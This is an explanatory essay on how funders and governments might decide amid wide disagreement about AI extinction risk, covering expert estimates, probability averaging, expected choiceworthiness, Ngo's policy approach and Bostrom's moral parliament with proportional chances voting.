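# Bargaining among AI Risk Worldviews: Moral Parliaments, Nash Bargaining and Proportional Resource Splits

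## The disagreement about AI risk and the usual ways to settle it

Many researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or permanently deprive humanity of control over its future. Others think this is nearly impossible. Institutions must still act, and often they can make only one choice for everybody. A foundation has one budget to allocate, a government either requires licences for the largest AI systems or does not, and a laboratory either releases a new model or holds it back. Worldview bargaining is a family of procedures for such cases that leave the conflicting risk estimates unchanged and give each worldview a share of the votes, bargaining power or money. Philosophers devised most of these procedures for people who are unsure which moral theory is true, so it is an open question how well they suit a disagreement that is largely about facts.

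### How far apart the estimates are

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or something comparably permanent. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports estimates ranging from 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, by the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun. In between, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 10–20% for the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, 10–25% for Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and 46% for the safety researcher Paul Christiano. People who have worked at leading AI labs also disagree widely. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%, while Geoffrey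 Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the chance of extinction at about 50% without naming a period. These estimates are hard to compare because some cover ten years and others a century or no stated period, and some count only extinction while others count any lasting loss of control. Nearly all also depend on what the speaker assumes about regulation and the pace of development.

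Surveys avoid part of that problem by asking many people the same question. In 2023 a large survey of AI researchers included a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority with very high estimates must have pulled up the mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with a Harvard audience's answers to nearly the same question. The audience's median fell in the 40–60% band, but its members had chosen to attend an event on the subject. The roughly tenfold difference in medians suggests that the results depend heavily on who is surveyed. Asking AI systems doesn't settle the disagreement convincingly either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence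 at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question.

The most careful recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute. Its panel, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), polls experts every month, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's estimates, from May and June 2026, of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of all people within a five-year period. If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert puts this at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, the medians rise to 1%, 5% and 10%. These medians reveal little about how far the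 extremes lie from the middle, but they show that the speed of AI progress alone changes the median expert's estimate for 2100 by a factor of five.

### An attempt to argue the gap away

If the two sides disagreed only because they had never worked through each other's arguments, a long discussion should bring them together. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 by having opponents investigate their disagreement together, and published the outcome in 2024 as *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The "concerned" group consisted of eleven domain experts referred by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the wider effective altruism community. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and debated online and on video calls.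 The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Their main task was to find "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change each side's estimate for 2100.

The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Nearly all the movement came from the concerned side, and many participants did not attribute it to the arguments. The final medians still differed by a factor of more than 160. Waiting for evidence did not look much more promising, since resolving one of the best cruxes the participants found would close only about 5% of the gap in expectation (1.2 of 22.7 percentage points).

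Each group could summarise the other's case well, so simple misunderstanding does not explain the result. The groups also agreed about a good deal. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics' median probability of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including very low human well-being and large falls in population, was 30%, against 40% for the concerned group. They disagreed about timing and starting points. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected it in 2450. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent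 ones. Concerned participants were also readier to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

Twenty-two people selected because they disagreed cannot show how divided the whole profession is. They do provide some evidence about persuasion, as does an earlier tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters discussed existential threats for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and that neither side materially moved the other. This is odd in theory, because Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same prior probabilities, and whose current estimates are common knowledge among them, must arrive at the same estimate. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors problematic,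 and the contrasting starting points in the collaboration look very much like different priors. If so, more discussion may not produce agreement before a decision is due.

### Facts, values and acceptable risk

A *worldview* is a package of factual beliefs, values and attitudes to risk that yields its own recommendations. A *camp* is the people who hold a worldview. Pessimists are the camp who think an AI catastrophe is likely, and optimists are the camp who think it is very unlikely. A *credence* is a degree of confidence, from 0 to 1, in a claim or a worldview. These two uses are easy to confuse. For example, a funder may have a credence of 0.3 in the pessimists' worldview, while the pessimists have a credence of 0.2 in catastrophe. A *weight* is the share of votes, bargaining power or resources that a decision-maker gives to a worldview. Many proposals set the weight equal to the credence,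 but a government might give equal weight to two large camps of citizens while thinking one of them is wrong.

Most of the open argument between the AI camps is about facts in the broad sense, which includes predictions and claims about cause and effect. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into separate premises. It compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk to find the premises on which the reasoning clashed. Of the clashes that did not follow from another clash, 40.1% concerned causal claims, 25.7% forecasts, 19.0% present facts and 11.1% values. LeCun and Yampolskiy are a typical pair. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether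 society could recover from a serious failure. The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the method, which is that speakers often leave their values unsaid. The models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises. However, participants in the institute's collaboration argued directly for months, which gave values plenty of opportunity to surface, and they too disagreed mainly because they had different expectations about the future.

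The camps do differ on some values. Field asked 111 AI experts whether some AI systems, now or in the future, might have a welfare that people should care about. On a five-point scale, the safety researchers averaged 4.29 and the academics 3.29. How much future generations matter is another question of values. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe a government that knows every effect of a carbon tax but still does not know what to do, because it cannot decide how to weigh people alive now against people not yet born. Similarly, two advisers who both put the probability of extinction at 5% will see very different stakes if one counts only people alive now and the other also counts everyone who would otherwise have lived.

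Those advisers could also agree on the probability and on the value of every life and still disagree about whether a 5% risk is worth taking. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) separates this issue from the size of the risk and examines the maximum probability of doom a benevolent planner would tolerate for faster economic growth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, against 42.0% of the public. There is less direct evidence on tolerance for risk. Field asked when humanity should build AI that outdoes the best human scientists, and found that safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon" while industry staff gave more varied answers. However, people who think AI is harmless and people willing to gamble would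 both answer "soon", so that answer is ambiguous.

In Field's survey, beliefs and wishes about AI clustered together. Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, that people could simply switch off a misbehaving system, and that powerful AI should arrive sooner. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to disagree on each point. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and roughly ten of the respondents were safety researchers, so the exact figures are not very reliable. The clustering is a reason to treat the dispute as one between whole worldviews rather than over single probabilities. It also makes a remedy harder to choose. Koçak and colleagues observe that research and evidence can narrow disagreements about causes and forecasts, but that disagreements about values call for negotiation or reframing.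 On that view, bargaining looks misplaced for the larger part of the dispute over AI risk, which concerns causes and forecasts. The best reply is that the evidence may arrive too late to inform the decision.

### Three usual answers

The simplest method is to average the probabilities and then maximise expected value. A decision-maker who weights the two groups in the 2024 study equally gets 0.5 × 0.12% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.06%. As an invented example, suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of damage, and a safety measure costs 5 units and removes a tenth of the risk. The measure is worth 20 units on the concerned group's estimate, 0.12 on the sceptics' and 10.06 on the average, so the decision-maker adopts it. Critics object that the larger estimate almost entirely determines the result. If the sceptics cut their figure to a tenth, the average would barely change, and neither group believes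 the average anyway.

Averaging of this kind handles only differences in probability. To cover differences in values as well, MacAskill and colleagues defend *maximising expected choiceworthiness*. The choiceworthiness of an option, according to a moral theory, is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. The decision-maker multiplies an option's choiceworthiness on each theory by the credence in that theory, adds up the products, and picks the option with the highest total:

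EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + …

Here C(T₁) is the credence in theory T₁, and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A on that theory. *Making decisions under moral uncertainty* illustrates the sum with a diner, Devon, who is choosing between a fish curry and a tofu curry. He has a credence of 0.25 in a theory on which fish suffering matters and 0.75 in one on which it does not. The fish curry scores −90 on the first theory and 10 on the second, and the tofu curry scores 5 on both. The fish totals 0.25 × (−90) + 0.75 × 10 = −15 and the tofu totals 5, so Devon should order the tofu even though he thinks the fish is probably the better choice.

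The main argument for this rule is that moral doubt should be treated like factual doubt, which is normally handled with expected value. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who is sure that eating a person is wrong but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out before deciding whether to eat chicken. The argument suits AI worldviews, which mix the two kinds of doubt. Where worldviews share all their values and differ only in probabilities, the rule reduces to averaging those probabilities. The usual objection is that adding up value across worldviews requires a common scale, and there is no agreed way to compare, say, a unit of pleasure on one theory with a satisfied preference on another. Without some limit, a very improbable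 worldview can also decide the outcome if the stakes it assigns are enormous.

A decision-maker can avoid the problem of scales by acting on whichever worldview seems most likely to be true, a rule that philosophers call *My Favourite Theory*. Devon would then order the fish, for a gain of 5 if his favourite theory is right and a loss of 95 if it is wrong. Similarly, a regulator with a credence of 0.51 in the optimists' worldview would take no precautions in case the pessimists were right, however little those precautions cost. What the rule recommends also depends on how one divides up the theories, as MacAskill and colleagues show with a case that is easy to adapt to AI. Suppose that a funder has a credence of 0.4 in the view of AI as a controllable tool and 0.6 in the view of it as an uncontrollable agent. The funder then notices that the agent view has two versions, a sudden loss of control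 and a gradual one, and gives each 0.3. The tool view is now the favourite, although the funder's opinion about whether AI is dangerous has not changed.

Choosing the option most likely to be right, instead of the theory most likely to be right, fixes that problem. But neither method can select a compromise that is slightly wrong according to every theory and badly wrong according to none. A moderate safety budget may be such a compromise, since pessimists would think it too small and optimists would think it wasteful.

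Worldview bargaining allows such compromises without first merging the camps' estimates into one number. A decision-maker can give each worldview voting delegates, a negotiator, or a share of the budget to be spent as its adherents think best.

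## Combining recommendations instead of averaging probabilities

Averaging can also lead a decision-maker to a conclusion that every camp rejects. Suppose a funder is considering a grant for a new alignment method, meaning a technique for making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Pessimists think alignment is very hard, so they give the method a 10% chance of working, but they value success at 10 units because so much would depend on it. Optimists expect AI to go well anyway, so they give the method a 90% chance of working and value success at only 1 unit. The grant's expected value is 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit for the pessimists and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 units for the optimists. A funder who weights the camps equally and averages the probabilities and the values separately gets 0.5 × 5.5 = 2.75 units. If the grant costs 1.5 units, this funder will pay for it even though both camps think it is worth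 less than that.

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, described the same mistake in 2022 in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*. His example is a student deciding whether to apply to MIT. On one worldview, the student will probably get in and then regret going, while on another, the student has almost no chance of getting in but would be happy there. Averaging these views gives a fair chance of a fairly good result, which is more encouraging than either worldview. Ngo calls the method behind this mistake the *epistemic approach*. People who follow it combine the worldviews' credences on each important claim, based on how accurate they judge each worldview to have been, and then act on the result. Ngo thinks this merges beliefs too early, before anyone has used them to work out what to do.

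The 2.75 is the correct expected value for a funder who thinks each camp has an even chance of being right about the odds and, independently, an even chance of being right about the value. That funder faces four equally likely possibilities, worth 1, 0.9, 9 and 0.1 units, which average 2.75. Most of the total comes from the 9, which requires the optimists to be right that the method will probably work and the pessimists to be right that the world badly needs it. This combination is unlikely because both answers depend on how hard alignment is, but averaging the odds and the value separately gives it the same weight as the other three.

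Ngo anticipates the reply that a careful person would average only the final expected values. In the example this gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, and the funder turns the grant down. He answers that people who defer to others mostly average claim by claim, and that averaging final values is seldom workable anyway. It faces the same two objections as maximising expected choiceworthiness: there is no common scale, and improbable worldviews with enormous stakes can dominate the result. Ngo thinks a common scale can be hard to find even when the dispute is factual, such as whether cultural change or technical research is the best way to influence the future. Where values differ, the units are arbitrary. Multiplying all of one worldview's numbers by 1,000 changes none of its recommendations but lets it dominate the average. A decision-maker could rescale every worldview's numbers to the same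 mean and variance across the options, but then the answer can depend on whether she lists "travel to Paris this weekend" as one option or as several.

### What the formal results allow

Suppose a group bases its probabilities only on its members' probabilities, and its values only on its members' values. Suppose also that it adopts any probability all its members share, and never chooses an option when everyone would prefer another. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* that such a group must take its probabilities from a single member. A rule that uses more than one member's probabilities has to give up one of these conditions.

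Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler require a group to respect unanimous preferences only on choices where everyone agrees about the probabilities. Under this weaker requirement, the group's probabilities and its values are both weighted averages of the members', as in the calculation that produced 2.75. A group may reasonably ignore agreement that rests on incompatible reasons, which economists call *spurious unanimity*. The camps' rejection of the grant is an example, since the pessimists think the method will probably fail and the optimists think the world hardly needs it. The case for ignoring their agreement is weaker here, though, because if the funder takes only the two complete worldviews seriously, the method is worth at most 1 unit whichever of them is true, and its price is 1.5.

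A group can also hold several probabilities at once. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proposes a condition that requires the group's beliefs to include every combination of its members' beliefs. This avoids committing to a single merged number, but a group that treats both 10% and 90% as live possibilities still needs a further rule to decide on the grant. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, allows each person to regard many probabilities as more or less plausible, and finds that a planner must still ignore somebody unless everyone agrees on which is most plausible. Even a slight difference on that point forces the planner to ignore somebody, and the AI camps are far apart.

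There is a case for merging probabilities, but with a geometric average instead of the ordinary one. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that if a group is to maximise expected utility and revise its beliefs correctly when evidence arrives, then under mild further conditions it must average its members' values in the ordinary way and combine their probabilities geometrically. For two equally weighted members, that means multiplying their probabilities for each outcome, taking the square root, and rescaling so the results add up to 1. The final medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration were 0.12% and 20%. Their geometric combination is √(0.0012 × 0.2) ≈ 0.0155 for catastrophe and √(0.9988 × 0.8) ≈ 0.894 for no catastrophe, which rescales to about 1.7%. The ordinary average was 10.06%. At 1.7%, the invented safety measure that costs 5 units is worth only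 1.7 instead of about 10, so the choice of average determines whether the decision-maker adopts it.

### The policy approach and its difficulties

In Ngo's alternative, the *policy approach*, a decision-maker first uses each worldview's track record to estimate how useful its advice is. She then works out what each worldview recommends across all her decisions, and which decisions matter most according to it. Finally, she combines the recommendations into one strategy, giving a worldview more influence where it has more weight and more at stake. Ngo suggests picturing a parliament in which delegates hold votes in proportion to their worldview's weight. In the grant example, both camps advise against paying 1.5 units, so any sensible combination does too, and nobody has to compare the pessimists' units with the optimists'.

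This approach also favors worldviews that give good advice, even if they aren't the best predictors. The rule "don't believe extreme claims" will be right far more often than wrong. But extreme claims are the most likely to lead to extreme opportunities, so a person who always followed the rule might lose more from one or two errors than she gained from all its successes. Conversely, a set of principles may give good guidance while predicting very little. Ngo adds that, on the epistemic approach, anyone who notices how many other people are as trustworthy as she is should almost never act on her own opinion. He thinks she should usually give her own worldview extra weight, because she understands it well enough to apply it.

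Ngo raises four difficulties for his proposal and thinks that none of them is fatal. The first is that plans are harder to combine than numbers. If one worldview recommends going left, another recommends going right, and the stakes are high on both, either choice will look terrible on one of them. He replies that such cases arise mostly in toy examples. Real decision-makers have many options and can usually find a compromise that sacrifices little of what matters most on each worldview. They can also split a budget among the worldviews, and since each worldview's adherents would fund the best projects first, half the money should achieve more than half as much as all of it would. His reply is less reassuring for AI, where some central choices, such as whether to release a particular model, are nearly binary.

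Advice is also harder to score than predictions. Someone who receives advice about a dozen areas of life may enter only one of them and never learn how the rest of the advice would have turned out. Ngo accepts that people will mostly rely on prediction records, but he wants them to treat those records as a proxy for the quality of advice. By that standard, overconfidence matters little if it doesn't change how the options rank, and correct predictions that most people rejected matter a great deal because they point to neglected opportunities.

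Another problem is that fixed weights give a worldview the same influence over everyone, even though some people are better placed than others to act on it. Ngo proposes imagining that representatives of the worldviews bargain before they know which world they will be in. Each would give up influence over unlikely situations and unimportant people in exchange for more influence elsewhere. This resembles a formal technique called negotiable reinforcement learning, though Ngo acknowledges that the details are an open problem.

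The last difficulty is that negotiation is complex. Representatives can negotiate well only if they understand one another's worldviews, and people turn to the policy approach because they lack that understanding. Representatives might also threaten one another. Ngo replies that people who are bad at comparing worldviews will still do better by merging plans than by merging beliefs, partly because everyone understands negotiation intuitively. He gives no evidence for this beyond its plausibility.

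The sharpest criticism came from a commenter who called the policy approach "totally the wrong direction". The commenter argued that most worldviews rest on a few claims about how the world works and make no strong predictions about anything else, so they seldom conflict and people can combine them piece by piece. Where worldviews do conflict, people should examine why each claim holds and where it might fail, instead of treating each worldview as a black box that produces recommendations. Ngo agreed that such examination is better when possible, but he pointed to the disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky makes few detailed predictions, but he holds that no realistic combination of circumstances solves the alignment problem, while Christiano holds that some do. These claims contradict each other and cannot be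 combined in one worldview, but the plans that follow from them may be largely compatible. The commenter replied that people should admit that one of the claims must be wrong and that nobody yet knows which. By then Ngo and the commenter suspected that they mostly agreed, since Ngo was concerned with decisions that cannot wait. The institute's collaboration, in which long discussion barely narrowed the gap, supports Ngo on that point.

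### How much weight to give Eliezer Yudkowsky

Ngo worked out much of this while arguing about how far people should trust Yudkowsky. In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which described Yudkowsky's record of dramatic and seemingly overconfident beliefs about technology. Ngo commented that deferring to such a person is mainly useful for learning which ideas to take seriously, and that the person's exact credences matter less. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, objected that this approach suits researchers but not people who must make decisions now.

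Shah's first example was whether funders should move nearly all their biosecurity money to AI. He took Yudkowsky's probability of doom from AI to be about 99.99%. If that is right, preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one world in 10,000, so the value of such work falls by a factor of 10,000. On Shah's own estimate, below 50%, it falls by less than half. Ngo replied that nobody should adopt Yudkowsky's view of how important AI is without also adopting his apparent view that money can do little about it. Deferring to someone on one question at a time loses the links between their answers, as averaging separately does in the grant example.

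Ngo then offered his own calculation for an organisation that would support Yudkowsky's work. He supposed that Yudkowsky was 90% confident in the claims behind his research and that everyone else was 10% confident. Halving Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence, and giving him 30% of the weight, yields 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205. Ignoring him yields 0.1, so the difference is only a factor of about two. Shah called this a crazy way to estimate cost-effectiveness. By the same method, he said, someone 70% sure that advocates of deworming are right and someone 50% sure would value deworming almost equally, however much better or worse it is than giving poor people cash. Ngo replied that he would work out a plan from each worldview and find a compromise between the plans, without comparing expected values across worldviews.

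This changed the question to how much the weights matter. Ngo gave Yudkowsky's worldview a weight of 15 or 20%, up from 10% earlier in the exchange, but doubted that the increase would change much. He argued that with millions of possible actions, the best projects on one worldview rarely obstruct the best on another, and each worldview's representatives would trade away most decisions to control the few they think crucial. Shah disagreed. Adherents of every worldview want money and time, so moving from 10% to 20% doubles what one group gets at the others' expense. Bargaining stops them from wasting resources on fighting each other, but it does not increase the total. Ngo answered that funders did not know how to spend more on alignment, so extra money would change little there. Shah replied that the weights also affect other resources. Doubling the weight from 10% to 20% would double the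 share of newcomers whom people introducing them to the field send towards Yudkowsky's research agenda, as well as its share of fellowship places. Political influence would also go to different causes.

The two positions assume different returns to additional funding. If a worldview has a few excellent, cheap projects, the first tenth of the budget pays for them and the second tenth adds little. But if each additional researcher contributes about as much as the last, doubling the worldview's share roughly doubles the result. Ngo's remark about funding described the field in 2022, and it doesn't support his position where good projects lack money.

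Ngo and Shah also disagreed about how to set the weight. A person is *calibrated* if, for example, about 70% of the things she calls 70% likely turn out to be true. Ngo considered calibration a poor guide to who gives good advice. Someone who gives a 50% chance of solving nanotechnology within a decade and someone who gives 90% will probably both recommend working on it. He also imagined a version of the futurist Ray Kurzweil who correctly predicts that computing power will drive AI progress, but because he thinks individuals can change nothing. This Kurzweil would deserve credit as a forecaster but have no useful advice. Shah replied that the imaginary Kurzweil has no preferences between plans, so his weight in a parliament would affect nothing. He agreed that the effects of a person's past advice would be the best measure if anyone could assess them. He and Ngo exchanged rough scores out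 of ten to compare the options.

| Basis for the weight | Ease of judging (Shah) | Link with future impact (Shah) | Link with future impact (Ngo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs and credences | 5 | 3 | 2 for calibration, 3 for being right about the direction |
| Coherence of the worldview | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Likely effects of past advice | 1 | 7 | no score, but "not that hard to evaluate" |

Shah scored coherence low because nearly all experts are coherent, so it does little to separate them. Ngo thought that experts' coherence drops sharply once they leave their conventional subjects, as they must when they discuss advanced AI. Ngo credited Yudkowsky's past advice with getting people to work on alignment much earlier than they otherwise would have. Shah thought this was probably right, but asked how many of them would have worked on it anyway, and how many machine-learning researchers had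 dismissed AI risk because Yudkowsky put them off. People also tend to hear only about the advisers whose ideas caught on, which creates a selection effect. The scores are guesses, but they show why Ngo's preferred standard is hard to apply. Both men wanted to know how well the advice would work, but only the less relevant evidence is easy to get.

### Do methods for moral doubt suit disagreements about facts?

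All this assumes that bargaining suits disputes about facts, although philosophers designed it for moral uncertainty. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt distinguished moral uncertainty from purely factual uncertainty, such as a traveller's doubt about whether to pack waterproofs. Even for moral uncertainty, they tentatively preferred maximising expected choiceworthiness to bargaining. For factual uncertainty, the standard advice is to assign each outcome one probability and choose the option with the highest expected value.

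Lloyd (2022), in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, defends proportional responses to moral doubt but not to factual doubt. He argues that a banker who gives 60% credence to a moral theory that favours global health charities and 40% to one that favours future generations should split her donations in those proportions. She knows exactly what each donation will achieve, so her doubt is purely moral. He thinks proportional responses to factual doubt look like a bias. For example, investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four-fifths into stocks.

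Splitting money in proportion to credence can lower its expected value. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) gives figures for a moral case that also fit a factual one. Suppose a donor is 60% confident that a dollar does 5 units of good in deworming and 1 in soup kitchens, and 40% confident that the figures are the other way round. Deworming has an expected value of 3.4 units per dollar and soup kitchens 2.6. A 60–40 split achieves 3.08, so the donor gives up about 9% of the expected good and gets nothing in return.

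A puzzle that Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss shows that bargaining can do better than choosing a hypothesis at random. A hundred miners are trapped in one of two shafts, with even odds on which. Blocking the right shaft saves them all, blocking the wrong one kills them all, and doing nothing saves 90. If the rescuers toss a coin to decide which hypothesis to act on, they save 50 people on average. But two negotiators, each certain about a different shaft, would both prefer 90 certain survivors to that coin toss, and could agree to do nothing. Expected value also recommends doing nothing, so bargaining does no harm here but adds nothing to a simple calculation.

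Lloyd gives three reasons for treating moral doubt differently from factual doubt, and they apply to AI worldviews to varying degrees. He argues that rival moral theories share no scale of value, whereas a person who doubts only the facts can measure every outcome on one scale, as a gambler does with dollars. LeCun and Yampolskiy come close to sharing a scale because both regard extinction as unacceptable, but two advisers who disagree about whether unborn people count morally do not.

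Lloyd also observes that maximising expected value works well over a long run of independent gambles, such as repeated bets on a die. Choices made under moral doubt are not independent in this way, because a theory that is right about one choice is right about every choice of the same type. The dispute over AI looks much more like moral doubt than like a series of dice rolls. If the pessimists are right that alignment is extremely hard, they are right for every grant a funder makes, and after extinction nobody would be left to recover the loss on later bets. This weakens one argument for maximising expected value, though other arguments for the rule do not depend on repetition.

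His remaining reason is that the question of how cautious to be about factual risks is itself a moral one. Someone who insists on treating factual and moral uncertainty alike, and who is unsure how cautious to be about facts, must also be unsure how cautious to be about morals, then about that uncertainty, and so on without end. Attitudes to risk are part of what separates AI worldviews, so a funder who simply maximises expected value already favours some worldviews over others.

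In the Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), Michael Plant compares two choices. In the first, a person can save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. In the second, the person can save one life or convert someone to a religion that values a saved soul as much as a billion lives, and the person thinks the religion has a one-in-a-million chance of being true. Plant finds the gamble acceptable in the first case and a mistake in the second, although the expected values match. This contrast counts against using bargaining to limit the influence of AI pessimists on someone who shares their values, because that person is deciding whether to guard against an event they think is unlikely but are sure would be terrible, as in the first case. But whether souls exist is at least partly a factual question, so the second case does not isolate moral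 doubt. Perhaps people reject that gamble because they distrust the religion as a whole, in which case they may be equally wary of any improbable worldview, including a factual one.

Two replies to the standard advice remain. Ngo argues that people often lack the ability to form one probability when worldviews differ this much. Merging the same two estimates can give either 1.7% or 10.06%, which gives him some support. *The Train to Crazy Town* adds that humans are fallible, and suggests that weighing all the stakes centrally and then staking everything on the best prospect may suit ideal agents but is "too risky for the rest of us". The strength of both arguments depends on how badly the merging would go, and further research can make merging easier.

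The other reply is that real worldviews mix facts with values. The funder Open Philanthropy practises *worldview diversification*, which means putting substantial money behind each of several worldviews it finds plausible. It cites doubt about how much a chicken matters compared with a human, the difficulty of predicting effects on the long-term future, and uncertainty about how to resolve such doubts at all. A funder could in principle average the factual parts and bargain over the rest, but she would have to separate beliefs that depend on one another, which is how the grant acquired a value of 2.75. This reply applies less to the dispute over AI than to Open Philanthropy's whole portfolio, because only about a tenth of the root clashes that Koçak and colleagues found concerned values. If a funder's advisers share values and an attitude to risk but disagree about a single probability, she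 has little reason to make them bargain. She can choose a method of averaging, explain why, and check whether another method would change the decision.

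## The moral parliament: delegates, vote trading and weighted lotteries

The parliament that Ngo pictures comes from a 2009 blog post by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* Bostrom was working with his colleague Toby Ord on what a person should do when she doesn't know which moral theory is true. For example, she might find two theories plausible, one concerned with total happiness and the other with average happiness, and be considering an action that would add 5 units to the total but lower the average by 2. Bostrom had no general formula for such cases, so he offered what he called a metaphor. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, the delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Someone who gives 10% probability to total utilitarianism and 90% to egoism would then live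 mostly selfishly, but might donate part of her income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would concede most other matters to secure the donation.

Bostrom acknowledged that he had not defined how the parliament sets its agenda, or fully worked out what would count as blackmail among the delegates, which he wanted to forbid. In 2014, users of the forum LessWrong tried to complete the model together in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, and produced several partial proposals. Ngo was still asking in 2019, in *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, whether anyone had treated the idea properly. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the fullest account. Its delegates represent moral theories, but the procedure does not require that, so a funder could instead seat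 pessimists and optimists about AI.

### Seats, motions, deals and votes

In the simplest version, the parliament has 100 seats and each worldview gets one seat per percentage point of credence. A larger parliament can represent fractions of a point. A funder with a credence of 0.3 in the pessimists' worldview gives them 30 delegates. If she later notices that the worldview has two versions, she may divide the 30 between them, but the total stays the same. This removes one weakness of following the favourite theory, the one with the highest credence, where dividing a theory into versions can change which theory ranks first and therefore the verdict.

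Newberry and Ord suggest convening the parliament when a decision has serious moral stakes and fairly well-defined options. They would use common sense to choose which motions go before the delegates, rather than include every conceivable option.

Delegates then negotiate, and may trade votes on one motion for votes on another. Suppose pessimists and optimists hold 50 seats each and face one motion on licences for large AI systems and another on public funding for AI research. The pessimists value winning on licences at 2 units and winning on funding at 1, and the optimists' values are the reverse. If everyone votes for what they want and a lottery settles each motion, each side has an even chance of winning either motion and expects 1.5 units. If the pessimists trade their votes on funding for the optimists' votes on licences, each side gets 2.

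If the pessimists hold two-thirds of the seats, they already expect 2 units without a deal, so a straight swap gains them nothing. A participant in the 2014 discussion applied a standard bargaining model to a case with the same structure. In the resulting bargain, the larger party wins its main motion outright and keeps a one-in-four chance of winning the other. A weighted average of the two sides' values would rate both outcomes of that second motion equally, so the bargain is not equivalent to averaging.

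Delegates may also propose new options, such as a compromise that both sides can accept. Each delegate then casts one vote on each motion. Newberry and Ord prefer *proportional chances voting*, in which each option's probability of winning equals its share of the votes.

### Why a large majority bargains with a small minority

Under ordinary majority rule, 90 optimists could ignore 10 pessimists. Suppose the parliament is choosing a safety budget. The optimists value no budget at 10, a moderate one at 9.5 and a huge one at 0, while the pessimists value them at 0, 8 and 10. A majority vote produces no budget. Under proportional chances voting, if everyone votes for their favourite, there is a 10% chance of the huge budget and a 90% chance of none, so the optimists expect a value of 9 and the pessimists 1. Both sides prefer the moderate budget to this lottery, so all 100 delegates vote for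 it. In general, a 90% majority should accept any compromise that loses it less than a tenth of what it would lose if the minority got its way.

A real lottery would sometimes select an option that almost nobody wants. Newberry and Ord therefore adopt a trick from Bostrom's post. The delegates negotiate and vote believing that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. Real legislators would soon notice the deception, but imaginary delegates can't because the person running the thought experiment decides what they know.

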